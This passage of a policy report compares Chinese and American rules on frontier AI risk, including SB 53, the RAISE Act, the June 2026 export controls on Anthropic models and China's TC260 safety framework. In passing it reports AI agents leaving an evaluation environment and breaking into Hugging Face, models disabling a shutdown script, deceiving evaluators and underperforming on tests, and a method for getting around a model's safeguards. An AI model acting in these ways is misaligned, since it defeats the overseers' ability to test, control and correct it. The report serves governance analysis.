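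There are signs that the CAC may use the system this way. In April 2026, it began a campaign against AI applications that had skipped filing, lacked adequate security reviews or broken other rules. Merits & Tree reported that the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 products. Sheehan said the campaign had led MiniMax to add safeguards against generating malicious code. He expected the CAC to add cyber tests to its filing process once Chinese models became more dangerous. Chinese institutions can already run such tests. When CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts.

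Informal pressure may also make the pre-release requirements stricter in practice than on paper. Sheehan said that the CAC had held weekly meetings with companies' policy staff, at least until a year or two earlier, and that a developer would be very bold to release a powerful model without warning the agency. Kevin Xu, who writes about Chinese technology, claimed on the same podcast that no Chinese company had ever skipped the warning or registration before a public release. The CAC has campaigned against unfiled applications, so his claim can be true only of the major developers.

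The filing system imposes compliance costs on companies, but mostly for controlling content. A developer can meet its published requirements without testing for weapons skills, cyberattacks or loss of control, so on the evidence so far it does not pass the cost check for frontier risk. New tests for these risks would change that, but only for public services. The Interim Measures don't mention the release of model weights, and people abroad can run an open-weight model without using any service in China. If a developer kept its strongest model for its own staff, that model would also remain outside the filing system.

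## What California and New York require of frontier developers

American state laws on frontier risk apply to the company that trains a model and deal only with catastrophic harm, whereas China's filing rules apply to a service and mainly test its output. The earliest of the state laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 only California's is in force.

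The three laws share most of their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they already amount to a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate them in those states as well as elsewhere.

### Which companies the laws cover

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training a model on scores for its own attempts). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds.

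Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, each train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Alder then uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, bringing its total to 1.05 × 10²⁶. Birch uses only 0.8 × 10²⁵, for a total of 9.8 × 10²⁵. Each company earns $420 million a year and has a parent company that earns another $100 million.

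Alder is a large frontier developer. Birch has no duties under SB 53, although it used only about 7 percent less compute and its model may be just as dangerous. If Alder had no parent company, it would still be a frontier developer but would have fewer duties.

| Under SB 53 | Alder | Alder without its parent | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety plan | Yes | No | No |
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | Yes | Yes | No |
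| Publish summaries of risk assessments at release | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No | No |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Face the law's civil penalties | Yes | No | No |

California requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and prohibits them from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. New York's main penalty clause also covers only large developers.

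A company that only fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model is probably outside SB 53, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the law's threshold amount of computing power. Neither state's definition depends on where a company is based. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it could cover a Chinese developer that offered a large enough model there.

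The thresholds may soon be out of date. Each year from 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. The department can't change the thresholds itself.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

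- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The single-incident condition excludes some serious harms. If a model helped with 20 unrelated attacks that each killed five people, 100 people would die without any one incident reaching the threshold. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. As a result, the law does little to limit how the American military uses frontier models.

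### The safety plan and the release report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which both laws call a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. It must also cover how the company reviews those measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. Other required subjects include the use of outside assessors, incident response and internal governance. New York requires the company to describe all this "in detail", a phrase missing from the California text.

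The company must review its plan at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

When any frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may include all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

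The report is due before or at release, so Alder could publish its report and its model at the same time. Officials would then have no time to read the report before customers start using the model.

### Reporting incidents

Both laws define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
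- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The last kind excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

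These definitions leave out many near misses. If a thief copied Alder's model weights but nobody got hurt, Alder would not have to report the theft. If a model escaped from a test environment without injuring anyone, Alder would have to report it only if the model had also deceived Alder in the way the law describes or caused catastrophic damage. Analysts who want early warning of loss of control would learn most from these cases.

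### Internal use and whistleblowers

Both laws apply to unreleased models. A large developer's plan must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, it can set another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York the state must agree to the change.

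SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

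These provisions do not cover most of a company's engineers, but California's general whistleblower law does. New York's final law has no whistleblower rules, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

### Penalties

In California, only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states can penalize a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement or not following its own safety plan.

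A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and 0.005 percent for one with revenue of $20 billion. Penalties for several violations could add up, but a single one would be small compared with the cost of delaying a release. The company might worry more about bad publicity.

### New York's amendments and the Illinois law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier, stricter version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute and banned the release of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The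 amendment replaced the original provisions with text close to SB 53, removing both the spending threshold and the ban on risky releases.

The new text does add a registration duty. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The duty falls short of a licence, because the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office doesn't assess the model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office, which large developers fund, may become more important later because it can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

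Illinois went further on audits. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's main duties. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes this as the first American requirement for independent audits of frontier models.

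| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

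An Illinois auditor would check a company's compliance and internal controls, which is different from testing what its model can do. If Alder set a very high threshold for dangerous biological skills in its plan and then followed the plan, an auditor could give it a clean report.

### What the laws leave to developers

Neither California's law nor New York's lets a regulator stop a release, though a prosecutor could still try to do so under other laws, which both statutes leave in place. The two laws set no limit on what a model may be able to do, and each developer chooses its own thresholds. They also don't require outside testing. A developer must explain its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they took part, but it could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none.

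California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. Even SB 1047 would not have required developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

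Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. He then convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch. SB 53 still uses size to decide which models it covers, so part of Newsom's objection would apply to it too. The main difference is that it demands little of the companies it covers.

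### Existing practice or an enforceable promise?

The laws' own findings support the case that they change little. Legislators in both states acknowledged that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" safety plans as an industry best practice. A leading laboratory could meet much of SB 53 with the plan and system cards it already had. Industry also influenced the texts. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53, and Andrews described similar pressure in New York in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Downs and colleagues identified the same selection problem in treaties.

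Supporters can reply that a company could ignore a voluntary plan without breaking the law. Suppose Alder voluntarily promises to let outside biologists test every new model for two weeks. If a rival announces a release and Alder cuts the test to three days without changing its plan, California can seek a penalty, and Alder's safety staff can report the breach with legal protection. The California Legislature also found that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, so the law may require more of those developers than of the leaders.

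However, Alder can change its promise more easily than it can break it. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a plan, and the 30-day rule appears to let Alder drop the two-week test, release its model and publish the change afterwards. Making promises enforceable may also encourage companies to promise less or to word their plans vaguely. SB 53 therefore passes the cost check only weakly, at best. It adds reporting duties and makes breaking a promise riskier, but it doesn't hold a leading developer to any commitment the developer is willing to remove from its plan.

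California has begun to revisit that choice. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them on the grounds that a California-specific regime could fragment regulation. The laws prepare for outside checks but do not require frontier developers to have their models tested. Later that month, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

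The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They call for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. In New York, a senator introduced a bill in May 2026 to require outside verification of developers' compliance, and the tracking site Smith Moses (2026) lists it as referred to committee.

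## Federal control over the release of American models

As of early December 2026, no federal statute in force requires developers to have frontier models tested or approved before release. But for 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone in response. A month later, House members introduced bills that would let officials restrict or shut down a model in an emergency.

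### From Biden's order to the March 2026 framework

President Biden's October 2023 order is the only executive order that has required frontier developers to report to the government. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, traces the compute thresholds in later state bills to Biden's order.

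Trump's December 2025 order targeted state governments. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to convince a judge that the law is invalid. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

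On 20 March 2026, the White House published its legislative framework for AI, a set of recommendations to Congress with no legal force. CSIS summarises its aim as a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. The framework also opposes any new federal AI regulator, according to *2026全球AI立法大变局* (Liu and Li, 2026).

### What the June 2026 order asks of developers

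The White House considered a stricter policy that spring. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of a possible order that would have companies release such models only "after they've been proven safe". A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

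The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency until 1 August to develop a classified test of models' cyber skills. They also had to decide how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government early access to its model or release the model without doing so. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* notes that the order authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance.

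The threshold depends on cyber skills, so it could miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make pathogens. Developers that take part may also learn little from the tests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that agencies need to share results only "as appropriate" and face no deadline for responding, and that developers have little chance to contest a model's designation. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, suggests that participation may still become an industry norm. If it does, the order could change what companies do, but as written it fails the cost check because a developer gives up only what it chooses to.

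### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff evaluate advanced models before release. CAISI can make recommendations, but it cannot license a model or block its release, so a company could ignore a worrying result.

The Asia Society recounts that in April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the new order. That pause would leave outsiders, including Chinese officials, with less evidence of what the tests find.

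The Energy Department also has relevant expertise. Its National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a broader evaluation programme under the department.

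### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter lets the department require a company to get a licence for particular exports without first publishing a general rule. Lutnick's letter covered two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and applied to every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

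*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites reports that another American company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The method apparently gave users unrestricted access to the models' cyber skills, such as writing working attack code. Anthropic said the government had not explained its specific national security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

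Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

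The first letter relied on two legal provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

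Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, though it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

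The government lifted the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This may have made the lawsuit moot, in which case the courts may not decide whether the department had the authority it claimed.

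Two weeks later, MacCarthy wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that the United States had "a de-facto licensing regime" for its AI models, with officials deciding which models the public could use, which to ban and which to reserve for approved users. This fairly describes what happened to Anthropic's two models in June, but it overstates what remained by July. A licensing regime would publish its criteria and apply to every developer whose models met them. Washington had used a contested power against one company and then withdrawn the order.

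The episode may still influence developers. Companies that saw Anthropic lose access to its customers overnight have a strong reason to cooperate with the voluntary process. The other developer's staged release suggests that officials can sometimes get what they want by asking. While it was in force, the June directive also passed the cost check, because Anthropic had to withdraw products it was already selling. But the directive restricted who could use the models without limiting their capabilities, and the department did not order Anthropic to stop training new ones.

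Commerce addressed remote access again in November, in a formal rule that took effect on the 19th. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces controls on access to advanced chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the main targets include data centres abroad that use such chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The controls make it harder for Chinese companies to train models on American hardware, but they do not require American developers to get approval before releasing their own models.

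### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The bill would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the bill would also establish CAISI in statute, which would make the centre harder for a future administration to abolish.

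On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same effort. Liu and Li call this bill the Great American AI Act too, but the two texts differ. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary restrict a model, and its duties increase with the developer's size.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
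|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report at release and report safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Register, publish and follow a safety plan, and have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Have a licensed outside verifier assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

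The bill's thresholds would cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue. A developer that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned $60 million in the past three years would have to publish a safety plan. California's SB 53 would not require one, because the company's revenue is below $500 million a year.

The yearly audit would check whether a developer followed its plan. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill leaves much of the method to the verifiers, but the Commerce Department would have to approve their plans. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

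The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order could last another 90 days, so the two orders could restrict a model for up to 135 days before the secretary had to make a new finding.

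The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised orders, but perhaps not orders like the June directive, which the department justified by the danger that foreign military intelligence would get access. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

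### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives the same day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their models. CSIS had found that mandatory shutdown powers were losing support in the states, where newer bills had dropped the requirement that SB 1047 contained. But the House bill came just after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

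It would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after any of these incidents:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- unintended behaviour by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
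- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The last definition is so broad that it could include fairly minor misbehaviour, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would apply to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents were undergoing an evaluation, but they had left the controlled environment meant for it.

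| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| When an order is possible | A catastrophic risk is present or impending | An incident has already occurred |
| Models a company uses only internally | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Time limit on an order | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None stated |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

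Companies that broke the Kill Switch Act's other rules, for example by failing to maintain a shutdown capability, could be fined $2 million a day. Officials could inspect a company's premises to confirm that it had carried out an order. The two bills might conflict if Congress passed both unchanged, because the FRONTIER Act would bar other federal action on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law authorising it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's procedure. On 6 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass his bill by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

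### What preemption could do to the state laws

Federal preemption could replace the state rules with stronger ones. California sets no minimum standard for safety plans, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to write one within 180 days. The bill would also close a gap in incident reporting by requiring developers to report a theft of model weights even if nobody got hurt. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the law.

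But the same bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the sponsors had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. A state might argue that an existing law is not "new", so courts may have to decide how much of those laws stays in force. California's whistleblower protections seem safer, because they fall outside the three areas. The state probably could not require the independent testing that Governor Newsom's November recommendations call for.

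The June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, but the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no end date. State requirements could lapse as soon as the bill is enacted, while developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal safety plans. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute and revenue thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so the bill might not cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

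If Congress preempted state AI laws without imposing federal duties, it would remove existing restraints and leave frontier developers with only the voluntary federal system and whatever general laws applied to them. Congress considered such a measure in 2025, a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, but dropped it.

### Orders that a successor can revoke

Trump or a successor could revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements when he took office. A Chinese official who wanted to rely on American restraint would therefore have to predict the result of the next election as well as the current president's intentions. The 1992 limits on nuclear testing were harder to undo, because Congress had written them into law and President George H. W. Bush could not cancel them by signing an order.

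Some presidential decisions outlast the presidents who made them. Nixon's successors kept to his renunciation of biological weapons, partly because they too saw little value in them. Biden and Trump, by contrast, disagreed about whether frontier AI developers should have any federal reporting duties.

An executive order would help a president who wanted to match Chinese restraint, because he could tighten or relax it without waiting for Congress. But he could also drop it after an election or a complaint from industry, and officials in Beijing might not be able to tell whether he was responding to China.

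## Frontier-risk provisions compared: China's safety framework and the state laws

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's nearest counterpart to the American state laws on frontier risk. China's compulsory filing process mostly tests what a model writes about politics and society, so Chinese officials have dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control mainly in the framework. The framework covers many more dangers than the state laws, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

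### Three versions in three years

TC260 has released each version during China's annual cybersecurity week in September, but different bodies have organised the drafting. The national computer emergency response centre led the work on version 2.0, according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For version 3.0, Xinhua names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data and technical support centre. Companies also take part. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0.

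The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use. It already included the danger that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training and to improve how they trace the end use of AI systems.

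China's safety framework listed loss of control last among its risks, under ethics, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. Its countermeasures for ethical risks were to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI in key sectors with emergency controls, but neither was designed for a model that tries to gain power.

Version 1.0 also proposed something close to the American compute thresholds. TC260 wanted officials to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and to require protection at every stage from design to maintenance. Version 1.0 gave no figure, and China's binding filing rules still use no such threshold.

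A year later, TC260 explained in the preface to version 2.0 that AI breakthroughs had been "beyond expectation". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the new version as a move from a static list of risks to managing risks throughout a system's life. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for research, deployment, operation and use. One is a way for developers to restore an earlier version of a model.

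Version 2.0 also introduced a third class, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on jobs, ethics and society. Geopolitechs says version 1.0 had this class too, but the 2024 text has only two classes. Version 2.0 also covered catastrophic risk more fully. Sheehan and Singer point to a passage on extremists who might learn about weapons from AI systems that look up documents as they answer. For loss of control, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and it put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI.

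Sheehan and Singer also describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 recognised that a flaw in such a model could spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals could use one to train malicious models. It proposed only to assess more carefully how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

### What version 3.0 covers

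In version 3.0, TC260 responds mainly to AI agents. In the preface, it describes AI moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and cyberattacks becoming more automated. On recursive self-improvement, it writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will go beyond what they can foresee and control.

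The framework's fifth general principle, carried over from version 2.0, concerns trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. It singles out agents whose behaviour escapes control as a risk that needs more work. Another principle promises timely action against risks to human survival and development, a category missing from the matching passage in version 1.0.

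The three classes of risk remain:

- Inherent risks come from the technology itself and include 17 items on models, algorithms, data and computing facilities.
- Application risks come from use and misuse. They begin with agents, robots and other AI with a physical body, and cyberattacks.
- Derivative risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI escaping human control.

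TC260 now lists deceptive models in the inherent class, alongside false answers and weak safeguards. It writes that a model trying to complete a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators or hide its real abilities. A text box gives reported examples, including models that disabled a shutdown script and models that deliberately did worse once they recognised a test. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the effectiveness of safety testing. In 2024 it had treated uncontrollable AI as a future problem, but two years later it described deception as a fault that some models already had.

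The section on cyberattacks similarly distinguishes misuse from autonomy. It covers attackers who need only give instructions in ordinary language, and fixed-rule defences that cannot keep up. It also covers an agent that starts an attack by itself while pursuing a legitimate task.

China's framework covers everything Chinese officials mean by AI safety, and frontier risk is only part of that. Some of the other risks it lists, such as inaccurate personal information and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software, would look out of place in an American law on catastrophic harm.

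#### The grading principles

Appendix 1 sets out how to grade risks, an approach introduced in version 2.0, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The higher the risk, the stronger the measures should be.

The factors can conflict. A chatbot with 100 million users ranks higher on scale than a much more capable research assistant that only 200 biologists use, but the research assistant ranks higher on intelligence and probably on setting. A regulator who gave most weight to scale would supervise the chatbot more strictly. The state laws would regulate the research assistant more strictly if it alone had crossed their compute threshold, because they do not take the number of users into account.

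Sheehan and Singer called the grading system in version 2.0 relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic. TC260 expected each sector's regulators to adapt the system to their own field. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

#### The agent risk framework

Appendix 2, a framework for managing the risks of agents, is three times as long as the grading appendix. The main text divides these risks into four groups. Suppose a laboratory uses an agent to order supplies:

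- Identity and permissions: someone steals the agent's login, or the laboratory gives it access to accounts it does not need.
- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands the order, or hidden instructions on a supplier's website give it a different goal.
- Tools: an attacker tampers with the payment software that the agent uses.
- Memory: the agent stores a false delivery address and keeps using it in later orders.

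These are mostly ordinary security problems, although the same weaknesses would make a more capable agent dangerous. TC260 took the same approach in its earlier report on agent threats. According to AI Safety in China, that report proposed standards for security tests for agents, connections between agents, and work that several agents do together.

### Guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick

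Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the framework's status on state television within two days of its release. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen says the framework "is not mandatory" but serves as a benchmark regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. In the fuller transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares the framework to a ruler.

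A regulator could not fine a company simply for ignoring the framework. But if a binding rule required the company to take adequate safety measures, the regulator could consult the framework to decide what was adequate. Wen also expected companies to follow it because doing so would win users' trust.

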